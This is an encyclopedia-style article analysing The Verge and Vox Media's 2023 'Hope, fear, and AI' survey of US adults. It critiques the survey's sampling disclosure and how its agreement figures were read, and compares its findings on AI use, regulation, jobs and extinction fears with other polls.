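# The Verge and Vox Media's 2023 "Hope, fear, and AI" survey of US adults

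## What was the survey, and how was it carried out?

*Hope, fear, and AI* is a report on how US adults used artificial intelligence (AI) and what they thought of it in spring 2023. The Verge, an American technology news site, published it on 26 June 2023 in an article by Jacob Kastrenakes and James Vincent. The report is based on a poll of more than 2,000 adults. Many of the questions were about generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, audio, video or code on request. Respondents also gave their views on regulation, jobs, and whether AI might become conscious or wipe out human civilization.

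### The organisers and the Trust Surveys

The Verge ran the poll with the Insights and Research team of its parent company, Vox Media, and with The Circus, a consultancy whose specialities include trend research and brand positioning. The credited study authors are Edwin Wong, a senior vice president at Vox Media, and Sebastian Fernandez, the founder of The Circus.

In its press release, Vox Media called the poll its fourth "Trust Survey", after surveys in 2017, 2020 and 2021. Those three covered attitudes to big technology companies, so they have no AI figures to compare with the 2023 results. They do show how much detail the publisher used to give about its methods. The Verge (2017) named its polling partner, Reticle Research, gave exact field dates, and said it had judged the sample representative against 2016 Census estimates. The 2020 article, which survives in Newslibre's *This Is What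 Americans Think of Twitter and Other Big Tech Companies*, gives an exact sample size and a margin of error but only the month of the fieldwork. *Verge Tech Survey 2021* (Lopatto, 2021) gives the same level of detail.

| Survey | Subject | Fieldwork | Respondents | Published margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Big tech | 28 September to 10 October 2017 | 1,520 | ±3 points |
| 2020 | Big tech | December 2019 | 1,123 | ±3 points |
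| 2021 | Big tech | August 2021 | 1,200 | ±3 points |
| 2023 | AI | April 2023 | "over 2,000" | None |

Readers of the AI survey cannot tell who drew the sample or whether the respondents were volunteers. A blogger made the same complaint about the 2020 survey, which had fuller notes, in ArnoldIT's *Facebook Is Definitely Evil* (2020).

The work also had a commercial side. The same partners ran a follow-up poll, the second wave, in December 2023. Vox Media's *What's next with AI?* (2024) presented its findings to readers and to "brands looking to understand and leverage AI tools". In May 2024 Vox Media signed a partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024), the deal includes developing products for Vox Media's advertising partners. The deal came after both polls and isn't evidence that anyone slanted the questions.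 The audience of brands may help explain why the organisers asked so much about which products people had heard of, and perhaps why they published so little about sampling.

### Fieldwork in April 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about five months before the survey. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter was already well enough known for other pollsters to ask about it. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), conducted from 3 to 6 April, told respondents that Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak were among those calling for a pause.

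A better-known warning came at least a month after respondents had given their answers, too late to affect them. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it. The Verge's introduction alludes to the statement when it links Altman to talk of a "risk of extinction", so a reader could easily mistake the poll's figures on human survival for a public reaction to it.

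The survey was carried out in April 2023 and published in June, but Vox Media later gave June as the survey date. Its 2024 article puts the first study in "late June 2023", and the slide deck for the second wave, *What's NEXT with AI?*, labels the earlier figures "June". Both documents from 2023 give April, as does the data company Statista in its entry for one of the charts, *Attitudes towards the usage of generative AI for copying artists' work* (2023). The two waves were about eight months apart. Counting from June shortens the gap to six months and overstates any monthly rate of growth by a third.

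### The methodology note

The survey sampled "over 2,000" adults in April 2023 to represent the "US Online Population", according to its methodology note. The note is a single sentence, and about half of it describes The Circus. The press release describes the survey more broadly, as a "representative study" of "adult Americans".

The online population is slightly smaller than the adult population. OPRE (2024), a US government research office, cites a Pew Research Center estimate that 5 percent of adults do not use the internet. Leaving out 5 percent of a population can shift a percentage by at most five points, and usually by far less. If 33 percent of online adults had tried an AI tool and nobody offline had, the figure for all adults would be about 31 percent. The press release therefore overstates the poll's coverage, though for most questions this is one of the poll's smaller problems.

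Vox Media's omissions are more serious. *Transparency Initiative Disclosure Elements* (2021), a checklist from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body of US pollsters, was in force at the time, though it binds only organisations that join AAPOR's transparency scheme. The Verge's report meets the simplest of its eleven items by identifying the work as a survey, naming the organisations behind it and briefly describing the population. It gives only approximate dates and an approximate sample size. The organisers published no statement of limitations and nothing on where they found the respondents, whether they set quotas or paid people, how they weighted the answers, or how they screened out careless and fraudulent ones. (Weighting means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and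 education.)

The wording of the questions is only partly public, because the report prints the statements that people agreed with but not the full set of answers on offer. At least one printed question, about whether people are "more worried or excited" about AI's effect on their own lives, looks garbled because the answers below it use the word "anxious". According to the Pew Research Center, even small differences in wording can substantially affect the answers.

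Some charts also omit their base, the group of which a percentage is a share. In one table, 44 percent agree that they have instructed an AI to imitate a writer, artist or well-known figure. That is almost certainly a share of AI users, since only one respondent in three had tried any of the listed AI tools, but The Verge's text describes them as "almost half of respondents". Lopatto was more careful in the 2021 article, noting for example when a figure covered only people familiar with a brand.

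Pollsters can disclose more than The Verge and Vox Media did, even for a quick online poll. In the same month, Morning Consult published its exact sample size (2,203 adults), the traits it used for weighting, a margin of error of 2 points, and tables with the question, the answer options and the number of people in every row.

### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range within which random sampling alone would usually place the true figure. For a simple random sample, at the customary 95 percent level of confidence, the formula in percentage points is

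margin = 1.96 × √(p × (100 − p) / n)

where p is the percentage found and n the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is 50. With n = 2,000 it comes to 1.96 × √1.25, or about 2.2 points. For charts that cover only AI users the sample shrinks to roughly a third, some 670 people, and the margin grows to about 3.8 points. Comparisons between generations of AI users rest on fewer people still.

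In practice, the margin of error is at least 2.2 points. Weighting usually makes estimates less stable because a few respondents end up representing many people. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) gives a margin of 2.6 points for a poll of 2,000 adult citizens in early June 2023, the same as for an unweighted random sample of about 1,420 people.

These calculations cover only chance error. They leave out the errors that arise when the people who answer differ systematically from those who do not, or when a question pushes people towards one answer. Dominitz and Manski (2024) argue that pollsters should publish a "total margin of error" that covers both kinds. It is based on the square root of the largest value the mean square error could have. The mean square error is the variance due to sampling plus the square of the bias. In a made-up survey of 2,000 people, the standard error, or typical size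 of a chance error, is about 1.1 points. With a bias of 4 points, the root mean square error is about 4.2 points. Interviewing 20,000 people would lower it only to 4.0, because a larger sample reduces only the chance error.

### What kind of panel?

How large the bias might be depends largely on how respondents joined the survey, which Vox Media has not disclosed. Online polls in the United States mostly use two kinds of panel. A probability panel is a standing group of people recruited by random sampling, usually from lists of home addresses or telephone numbers, so that nearly everyone has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, who often join after seeing an advertisement and in return for small payments. The formula above depends on each adult's chance of ending up in the panel, which nobody can calculate for an opt-in panel.

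The phrase "US Online Population" is a weak sign that the survey used an opt-in panel, though a probability panel is still possible. Probability panels generally aim to cover all adults, and some interview a small fraction of their members offline, as Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* explains.

Opt-in samples can be much less accurate than probability-based ones. In the summer of 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, 29,937 adults in all. It aimed for 5,000 people in each sample to keep chance errors small. Pew published the result under the title *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. The polling company Gallup advises against using opt-in samples at all for topics closely tied to internet access, and trying out new AI tools, a subject of the Vox Media poll, is plausibly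 such a topic. People who answer online surveys for money may be more willing than other people to experiment with a chatbot, in which case the poll would overstate AI use. Weighting by age or education would not fully correct for that.

Outsiders don't know which panel the AI poll used or what quality checks were run, so they cannot rule out a failure in those checks. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, describes such a failure at the polling firm YouGov, which had to apologise for surveys from 2024 that seemed to show young Britons returning to church. YouGov had failed to switch on some of its fraud controls, and its client, the Bible Society, had no way to see this. Nothing suggests that the AI poll had a similar problem.

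If the panel was opt-in, Vox Media was right to print no margin of error. Under AAPOR's checklist, pollsters may report measures of precision for such samples only if they describe the underlying statistical model in detail. They are also supposed to state which kind of sample they used. Readers of this survey have no such statement, though one sentence would have been enough. A footnote to a 2020 poll published by the advocacy group Accountable Tech (2020) explains that the respondents had volunteered for the panel, that "no estimates of sampling error can be calculated", and that a random sample of the same size would have had a margin of error of 3.1 points. The current edition of AAPOR's rules, *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), now requires a notice of this kind whenever pollsters give no measure of precision for an opt-in sample.

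### How to read the "agree" percentages

Many of the report's best-known figures come from tables with one column, headed "Agree". Respondents rated how far they agreed with each statement. Market researchers often reduce such ratings to a "top-two-box" score, the share of respondents who chose either of the two most agreeing options. On a five-point scale, the score would count "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree" but leave out neutral answers. On a seven-point scale, it would also leave out mild agreement.

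The slides for the second wave repeat the 2023 report's statements on regulation under the label "Top 2 Box". The first wave probably used the same scale and summarized the answers the same way, but the 2023 report uses only the word "Agree". The number of points on the scale is unknown.

Because neutral answers are not shown, subtracting the "agree" share from 100 does not give the share opposed. In another poll from the same spring, Verasight's *Fewer than a third think ChatGPT is good for society* (2023), 29 percent of respondents agreed that ChatGPT benefits society, 22 percent disagreed, and 49 percent neither agreed nor disagreed. Subtraction would have put the share opposed at 71 percent.

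The Verge misread its own data by counting everyone who did not agree with a statement as disagreeing with it. In its poll, 36 percent agreed that companies should not be allowed to produce a "conscious" or "sentient" AI, terms the survey left undefined. The article describes the remaining 64 percent as "close to two-thirds" who "don't have an issue with companies trying to make one". Some of them surely had no objection, but an unknown number had no opinion. The Donut's *Are people actually using AI?* (2023), a newsletter item from the next day, repeats the error. The Verge also concluded that a majority did not want limits on AI imitating artists, because only 43 percent agreed that companies should prevent AI from making derivative work.

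Agreement figures can also be too high because some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they see, whether out of politeness or haste or because they have never thought about the matter. Survey researchers can check for this tendency, called acquiescence, by showing half the sample the opposite statement, or avoid it by asking people to choose between two positions. The report contains no reversed statements. Its four items on regulation all favour stricter rules, and agreement with them runs from 76 to 78 percent, although they range from a general call for laws to a ban on unauthorised deepfakes. Broad support would produce this pattern, but so would acquiescence. This is less of a concern for the questions on whether people felt more anxious or more excited, because they present both feelings together.

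## What did it find about AI use, creative work and regulation?

By April 2023, about one in three US adults had tried an AI tool, according to The Verge. ChatGPT was by far the best known of the six tools listed in the survey. The others were Microsoft's Bing search engine with ChatGPT built in, Snapchat's chatbot My AI, Google's chatbot Bard, and the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion.

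| Tool | Have used it | Have only heard of it | Have never heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20% | 37% | 43% |
| Bing with ChatGPT | 12% | 34% | 54% |
| My AI (Snapchat) | 12% | 33% | 55% |
| Bard (Google) | 10% | 28% | 62% |
| Midjourney | 7% | 18% | 75% |
| Stable Diffusion | 6% | 17% | 77% |

People were talking about AI more than they were using it. Vox Media reported in its press release that 44 percent of respondents heard AI mentioned in conversation several times a week, rising to 61 percent among Gen Z (people born from about 1997 on).

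The "one in three" probably comes from a separate question, not from the table. According to Vox Media's slides for the second wave, that question was whether people had used any new public tools that "claim to be powered by AI", followed by a few examples and "etc". Someone who had only used a photo app with an "AI" filter could truthfully answer yes. The Verge called the definition of an AI tool "extremely fuzzy" because companies were adding AI features to familiar software such as Photoshop and Gmail.

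### Checking the use figures against other polls

Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) reported that 14 percent of adults had used ChatGPT, compared with 20 percent in the Vox Media poll. Pew surveyed 10,701 members of its randomly recruited panel from 13 to 19 March, a few weeks before the Vox Media poll. Random sampling could explain a gap of about 2 points between samples of these sizes, but not 6.

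Almost the same share of respondents had heard of ChatGPT in both polls, 58 percent in Pew's and 57 percent in Vox Media's. Among those who had heard of it, about 24 percent in Pew's sample and 35 percent in Vox Media's had used it.

Wording probably accounts for part of this. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 123 Internet Topline* (2023) shows that Pew asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had used it for entertainment, to learn something new or, if they had a job, for tasks at work. Someone who had typed one question out of curiosity might have said no each time. Vox Media's respondents only had to pick "I've used it" from three options. Pew Research Center's *Americans' use of ChatGPT is ticking up* (2024) reports that when Pew simply asked people in July 2023 whether they had ever used ChatGPT, it got 18 percent. That figure includes three more months of growth,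 so 20 percent in April still looks a little high, but it is not an outlier, because Statista also got 20 percent in its own consumer survey of March and April 2023.

The "one in three" figure is much harder to reconcile with other polls. From 20 to 24 April, Ipsos asked 1,008 members of its probability panel whether they had ever used a text-based or visual generative AI system, and named ChatGPT, DALL-E, Bard, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion as examples. In Ipsos' *Americans hold mixed opinions on AI* (2023), 16 percent (±3.3 points) said yes, which is half of Vox Media's figure from the same month.

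Most of the gap concerns tools other than ChatGPT. If 33 percent of adults had used an AI tool and 20 percent had used ChatGPT, then about 13 percent had used AI tools but not ChatGPT. The probability panels suggest there were very few such people, since they found that 14 percent had used ChatGPT and 16 percent had used any generative system.

The Vox Media question's broad wording would include some of them. Ipsos's own results varied with the label used. In its polling about six months after ChatGPT's release, 16 percent said they had ever used a generative AI system, but 20 percent said they had used an "AI chat or text program" in the past month. Presumably some people were thinking of the chat windows on shopping and banking sites.

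The sample may also be part of the reason. Ten percent of adults is about 26 million people, which is a lot for Bard, since Google was still releasing it through a waiting list in April 2023. Snapchat didn't open My AI to users without a paid subscription until 19 April. Some respondents may have ticked "I've used it" for products they had barely encountered, a known risk with paid survey respondents.

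Surveys of internet users can differ much more from Pew's results. *59% of U.S. internet users are already on ChatGPT, BofA survey finds* (Pastis, 2023), published the same day as The Verge's report, gave a figure roughly three times Pew's from July. For generative AI in April 2023, 16 percent is the better estimate. Vox Media's 33 percent more loosely measures contact with anything sold as AI.

### The chart of users by generation

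The Verge also presented AI use as numbers of people: 34.9 million in Gen Z, 36 million Millennials, 15.8 million in Gen X and 4.8 million Boomers, for a total of 91.5 million. The Federal Register's *Estimates of the Voting-Age Population for 2023* (2024) puts the number of US adults in July 2023 at 262.1 million, so the total is 35 percent of adults, close to one in three.

The Gen Z figure looks wrong. The Verge gave no birth years, so the shares below use the usual generational boundaries and population figures from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Estimates of the Resident Population by Single Year of Age*.

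| Generation | Adult ages in 2023 | AI users in the chart | Adults in the population | Implied share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 18 to 26 | 34.9 million | 39.2 million | 89% |
| Millennials | 27 to 42 | 36.0 million | 72.7 million | 50% |
| Gen X | 43 to 58 | 15.8 million | 65.3 million | 24% |
| Boomers | 59 to 77 | 4.8 million | 67.9 million | 7% |

It is hard to believe that nine in ten adults aged 26 or younger had used an AI tool but only half of those slightly older had. According to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026), 33 percent of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT by July 2023.

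One possible explanation, though only a conjecture, is that somebody multiplied the survey's percentage for Gen Z by the size of the whole generation, including children. About 69.3 million Americans were aged 11 to 26 in July 2023, and 34.9 million is almost exactly half of them, which would put Gen Z's rate level with the Millennials'. If only adults were counted, Gen Z would have about 20 million users and the total would fall to 76 million. That is 29 percent of all adults, or 31 percent of adults online, slightly less than the survey's one in three.

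Alternatively, the chart might show the size of an age group instead of its number of AI users, because the Census Bureau's estimate for people aged 18 to 25 in July 2023 is also 34.9 million. But that estimate did not exist when The Verge published its report in June, and Gen Z's oldest members were already 26. Vox Media could settle this by publishing the percentages behind the chart. The general pattern, with younger adults using AI far more than older ones, is reliable because Pew found it too.

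### What people made with AI

Most AI users had asked a tool to answer a question (68 percent) or help them brainstorm (54 percent). Fewer had used one for photos (37 percent), music or videos (31 percent each), designs or stories (29 percent each), artwork (27 percent), data analysis (26 percent), emails (25 percent), blog posts (19 percent), or coding or song lyrics (18 percent each). The Verge wrote that creative experiments were "most common", which is true only if you exclude the top two uses.

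More people reported using AI to make music or videos than artwork, which is surprising because, as The Verge noted, image generators were much more advanced than tools for audio or video. The question's wording may explain this, since in the second-wave slides it covers using AI to help "create (or edit)" something. Cleaning up a recording or trimming a clip with an AI feature would therefore count.

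All these percentages are shares of AI users, which makes them easy to misread. Under the heading "Most people thought AI did a better job than they could have", The Verge listed eight kinds of work. Between 45 and 61 percent of the people who had used AI for each kind thought the result better than what they could have produced themselves. Only 4 to 11 percent thought it worse. The Verge's text suggests that artwork had the highest score, 61 percent. As a share of all adults, that gives

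1/3 × 0.27 × 0.61 ≈ 0.055

or between 5 and 6 percent. "Most people" in the heading is therefore about one adult in eighteen.

The calculation assumes that the 27 percent is a share of AI users, that everyone who had made artwork rated it, and that the 61 percent is the score for artwork. If artwork had the lowest of the eight scores, the result would be 4 percent. The calculation also assumes that the survey's figure of one in three is accurate. Using Ipsos's 16 percent instead would bring the result below 3 percent.

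The 61 percent figure is based on only about 180 of the roughly 670 AI users in the sample. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 7 points. The standard was also easy to meet, since a person who cannot draw may prefer almost any competent picture to their own.

Forty-four percent of AI users, or about 15 percent of adults, had told an AI to imitate a writer, artist or well-known figure. If the 44 percent were a share of all adults, at least a quarter of the people who said they had done this would never have tried an AI tool.

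### Artists and compensation

The 44 percent appears in a table with two opinions. Seventy percent agreed that artists should get compensated when an AI creates content "explicitly designed to resemble" their work. Forty-three percent agreed that companies should prevent AI from creating work derivative of other work, such as that of artists, writers and musicians. (The other 57 percent were not necessarily opposed.)

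If all three figures in the table have the same base, the two opinions come from AI users only, and The Verge's statement that "most people" favour compensation goes beyond its data. A poll from the same month makes it more likely that the opinions come from AI users only. For *Artificial Intelligence in America* (2023), the consulting firm Global Strategy Group surveyed 1,000 registered voters online from 13 to 16 April 2023 and asked whether content creators should be paid if AI uses their work to generate something new. Of all voters surveyed, 42 percent said yes, 24 percent said no and 34 percent did not know. Among those who had used ChatGPT, 66 percent said yes, close to the 70 percent in Vox Media's survey.

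The match could be a coincidence, since ChatGPT users were a small group in that poll, no more than about 160 people. The questions also differed in ways that would raise Vox Media's figure, whichever group it covers. Vox Media described deliberate imitation of a particular artist, which sounds more like taking something than general use of existing material does. Global Strategy Group also offered a "don't know" option, which a third of people chose. Still, the safest reading is that 70 percent of AI users favoured paying artists whom an AI deliberately imitates, and that support among all adults was probably lower.

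If the same people answered both questions, at least 14 percent of them had asked an AI to imitate somebody and also thought that artists deserve payment for it, because 44 percent had done the first and 70 percent thought the second, which adds up to 114. The Verge wrote in the table's heading that many people had copied an artist and that many wanted to ban the practice. These two groups might not overlap at all, since their shares, 44 and 43 percent, add up to less than 100.

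In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 54 percent of adults said that generative AI programs need to credit their sources. That is a smaller majority than The Verge's survey found for payment, but the two results are not directly comparable, because crediting a source costs an AI company much less than paying it.

### Regulation

About three-quarters of respondents agreed with each of four statements on regulation:

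- "Regulations and laws need to be developed regarding the development of AI" (76 percent).
- AI models should have to be trained on fact-checked datasets (76 percent).
- Digital content created with AI should have to carry a clear statement of that fact (78 percent).
- Making video or audio deepfakes of a real person without explicit permission should be illegal (76 percent).

The Verge acknowledged that many popular principles would be hard to enforce, and gave fact-checking language models' training data and banning deepfakes as examples. Developers train language models on far more text than anyone could check, and much of it, such as fiction and opinion, is neither true nor false. A ban on deepfakes would be hard to enforce because makers can be anonymous and can run image generators on their own computers. Labelling would also be hard to enforce, because anyone who wants to deceive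 can leave the label off.

None of the four statements mentioned a cost or named a regulator. Support was much lower when Global Strategy Group asked voters about a specific regulator, a federal agency that would oversee AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Fifty-two percent were in favour and 27 percent against, with the rest unsure. Most Americans in April 2023 probably wanted more rules for AI, but a figure near 76 percent measures approval of the idea, and support for an actual law could be much weaker.

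### The second wave

In December 2023 Vox Media and The Circus ran another poll of more than 2,000 people. Two in five had used an AI tool, up 7 points. Random sampling alone gives that change a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true rise could be anywhere from 4 to 10 points. The increase averages 0.9 points a month over the eight months since April, or 1.2 if counted from June, as in the slides.

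On one slide, Vox Media described use as "nearing majority of Americans", which overstates a figure of two in five. Elsewhere in the same presentation, it concluded that "new adoption is slowing but many are becoming super users". The slowdown is plausible. If hardly anyone had used such tools before ChatGPT came out, use took about five months to reach a third of adults and another eight to rise 7 percentage points. Pew found that ChatGPT use grew at a similar pace, from 18 percent in July 2023 to 23 percent in February 2024.

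The evidence for "super users" is that two-thirds of AI users used the tools at least weekly, and four in five had found at least one use for them. Email was the fastest-growing use. Sixty-one percent of Gen Z and 53 percent of Millennials reported using AI tools in place of search engines, though it is unclear whether those are shares of all respondents in each generation or only of AI users. Only 16 percent of respondents called AI-made content "often good". According to Vox Media's summary for readers and brands, most people thought AI could improve their own skills but did not think it was outperforming professionals.

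The slides report that 85 percent of respondents wanted more government rules on the creation of AI tools, and call this "near universal agreement". This does not show a rise from 76 percent, because the new question asked whether there needs to be "more or less" regulation, which offers no middle position and so pushes undecided people towards one side. Support for the four statements from April was still about three-quarters. Only 51 percent believed that government regulation would put more safeguards in place and make society safer, so many of the people who wanted more rules had doubts about what they would achieve. Three-quarters wanted companies to bear responsibility when AI actions end badly.

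### Use in 2025 and 2026

Adoption kept rising after the second wave. Pew's figure for ChatGPT use rose to 34 percent in 2025 and 44 percent in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), though Pew changed the question slightly in 2026, when it began asking about other chatbots too. Forty-nine percent of adults now use some chatbot, up from 33 percent in summer 2024, and 24 percent use one daily. Google's Gemini, the successor to Bard, is second to ChatGPT at 24 percent.

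The age gap has narrowed in relative terms, though it remains wide.

| Adults who have used ChatGPT | July 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18 to 29 | 33% | 61% |
| Ages 30 to 49 | 21% | 55% |
| Ages 50 to 64 | 13% | 37% |
| Ages 65 and over | 4% | 19% |

Looking things up is still the most common use. In Pew's 2026 survey, 42 percent of all adults used chatbots for this. The nearest equivalent in the Vox Media poll was 68 percent of a third of adults, or about 23 percent of all adults. Pew also found that 24 percent of adults create or edit images or videos with chatbots, and 38 percent of employed adults use them for tasks at work.

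A Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, reported in Hot Air's *AI Use is Up*, had very similar results where the questions overlap. It found that 24 percent had used AI to create images, up from 16 percent in April 2025, and 20 percent had used it for medical advice, the same share as in Pew's survey. It also found that 51 percent had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37 percent a year earlier.

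As AI use has grown, the share of adults with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively has also risen, from 62 percent in 2024 to 67 percent in 2026, according to Pew.

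## What did people expect for jobs, society and human survival?

In the survey, 68 percent of respondents expected AI to threaten privacy, 67 percent expected governments and companies to misuse it, and 63 percent expected it to cause job losses. Smaller majorities, 51 percent each, expected it to lead to new medical treatments and "economic empowerment".

Seventy-four percent of respondents expected AI to have a large or moderate impact on society, compared with 69 percent for electric vehicles, 60 percent for virtual reality, 52 percent for augmented reality and 34 percent for NFTs, a kind of tradable digital token. The Verge merged "large" and "moderate" into one figure, so readers cannot tell whether people thought AI would change society much more than electric vehicles would. Vox Media also reported that 47 percent expected disruption in their own sector and that 69 percent saw a need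 for major social change.

### Anxious, excited or both

Two questions asked people to weigh their anxiety about AI against their excitement.

| Feeling about AI's potential impact | On society | On personal and professional life |
|---|---|---|
| More anxious than excited | 29% | 31% |
| More excited than anxious | 21% | 20% |
| Equally anxious and excited | 32% | 31% |
| Neither | 18% | 18% |

The Verge said the mood leaned "just slightly, toward pessimism", while Vox Media's press release about the same data called Americans "cautiously optimistic". The Verge's description fits better, because anxious respondents outnumbered excited ones by 8 points on the first question and 11 on the second. The margin of error on such a gap is about 3 points in a random sample of 2,000.

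How worried the public looks also depends on whether a poll lets people say they are equally concerned and excited. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) lists a July 2023 poll of voters commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution on AI. That poll found 62 percent concerned, 21 percent excited and 16 percent neutral. If people with equally mixed feelings count as concerned, The Verge's figures for society are almost identical, at 61, 21 and 18 percent. The match may be a coincidence, since the two polls covered different populations, but it suggests that many people with mixed feelings would call themselves concerned if they had to choose.

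### Have the expectations changed?

Some of the 2023 expectations look much the same three years later. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of a probability-based panel survey, with about 1,300 adults in each. Respondents said whether they expected AI's effect on each area over the next ten years to be positive, negative or equally both.

| Area | Vox Media poll, April 2023 | Annenberg survey, 2026 |
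|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 68% expected threats | 69% expected a negative effect |
| Jobs | 63% expected losses | 58% expected a negative effect |
| Medicine | 51% expected new treatments | 57% expected a positive effect on research |
| Economy | 51% expected "economic empowerment" | 19% expected a positive effect |

The economy is the exception. People may have become gloomier, but the questions also differ. "Economic empowerment" sounds positive, and some people might gain it even if the economy as a whole suffered. Annenberg's respondents could also choose a negative answer, and 38 percent did.

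### Job fears and what has happened to jobs

Some of the 63 percent who expected job losses may have expected new jobs to make up for them. In a June 2023 YouGov poll, 54 percent expected the total number of jobs to decrease and 12 percent expected it to increase, according to AI Impacts. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that by August 2025, 62 percent thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created and only 7 percent thought the reverse. The clearest evidence of a rise in pessimism about jobs comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent a year earlier.

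Fewer people worry about their own jobs. In the YouGov survey, 22 percent of employed people were very or fairly worried about AI's impact on their current job. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 29 percent of adults worried about losing their job or some of their hours. Because 30 percent of the adults surveyed were not working, that is about 41 percent of those with jobs. Worry seems more common when the question covers the whole household. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of June 2026, reported by Konduparty (2026), 53 percent worried that AI could put them or someone they live with out of work. The poll covered 4,531 adults, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026).

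So far, AI has caused fewer job losses than people feared. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that US workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent on average. By comparison, workers in a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey put their chance of losing their job for any reason within one year at 13 percent on average.

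The 20 percent figure is the average of workers' estimates of their risk of being replaced, not the share of workers who expect to be replaced. A worried minority pulls up that average. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, 40 percent of those who used generative AI at work, and 53 percent of those who did not, put the risk below 5 percent.

Hartley and colleagues compared occupations whose tasks generative AI can largely do with occupations it barely touches. If AI were destroying jobs, job postings should have fallen and departures should have risen more in the exposed occupations as the technology spread. The estimates point slightly in that direction, but none is statistically distinguishable from zero, and they are precise enough to rule out mass displacement. This method would miss losses that hit every occupation equally, and Hartley and colleagues also cite several studies that found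 harm to young and entry-level workers. None of this proves the 2023 respondents wrong, because they gave no date for the job losses they expected.

Evidence is mixed on whether using AI makes people less worried about jobs. Workers who used it on the job gave themselves a 25 percent chance of losing that job to AI, compared with 18 percent for non-users, and the fear rose with hours of use. A survey of 51,993 Americans that YouGov conducted for the AI company Anthropic in late 2025 seems to show the opposite. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*, 54 percent of daily users at work feared job losses, compared with 70 percent of people who did not use AI at all. Both results can be true if the people who use AI most worry less about jobs in general but are more aware that it can do their own work.

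### Thirty-eight percent and the end of civilization

Thirty-eight percent of respondents agreed that AI will wipe out human civilization. The statement, as The Verge reported it, gave no date or probability, so someone who expected this within ten years could agree with it, as could someone who expected it centuries from now. Some people's tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of content may also have raised the figure.

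Other pollsters asked about the same fear in the spring of 2023 and got results ranging from 4 to 61 percent. YouGov surveyed 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 adults later that month. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 4,415 adults in May, and Reuters published the results in *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit, asked about it in its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025).

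| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | AI is the likeliest cause of human extinction | 4% |
| Rethink Priorities | Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities | The same, within 50 years | 22% |
| The Verge | AI will wipe out human civilization | 38% |
| YouGov | AI is at least somewhat likely to end humanity | 44% |
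| YouGov | At least somewhat concerned that it will | 46% |
| Anthis and colleagues | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 48% |
| Reuters | AI could put humanity's future at risk | 61% |

These questions measure different things. Someone who sees a one percent chance of catastrophe could agree with the Reuters/Ipsos statement, because it is only about what could happen. Concern depends on both how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be, so people can reasonably be concerned about something unlikely. Only Rethink Priorities set a deadline, and its figures are much lower. The lowest figure comes from asking people to choose the single most likely cause, and someone alarmed by AI could still choose nuclear war.

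Results also differed between two polls, listed by AI Impacts, that asked for a numerical probability. In March 2023, the polling company Public First offered six answers for the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years, and the median choice was 1 percent. In June, Rethink Priorities asked for the probability of extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 15 percent.

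People may hold such views weakly. In the YouGov poll, 25 percent considered an alien invasion at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Before YouGov mentioned any causes, 43 percent were concerned about the end of the human race. When it then asked about specific causes, 46 percent were concerned about AI ending the human race and 66 percent about nuclear weapons. These answers are inconsistent, because everyone concerned about a specific cause of extinction should also be concerned about extinction in general. Rethink Priorities found that 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in daily life, and warned that questions on such an unfamiliar subject might produce "pseudo-opinions", answers with no real attitude behind them.

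The other reading is that the concern is real but dormant, and surfaces when someone raises the subject. YouGov had asked about concern in a larger poll a few days earlier, after questions that might have alarmed people. Critics objected, so in the second poll YouGov moved the question ahead of the one on pausing AI research, and added other possible causes of extinction and the option of calling extinction by AI impossible. The result was 46 percent both times. Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't explain the concern well either, because 63 percent of frequent users were concerned, compared with 37 percent of people who never used AI. (Age may explain part of that gap, since adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those 65 and older.)

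Most people also supported a six-month pause on some AI development. In YouGov's second poll, 57 percent supported it when they saw no arguments, and 60 percent did when they saw arguments from both sides. Rethink Priorities found 51 percent in support, twice the share opposed. It concluded that the public would be broadly receptive to efforts to reduce the risks, although everyday worry was low.

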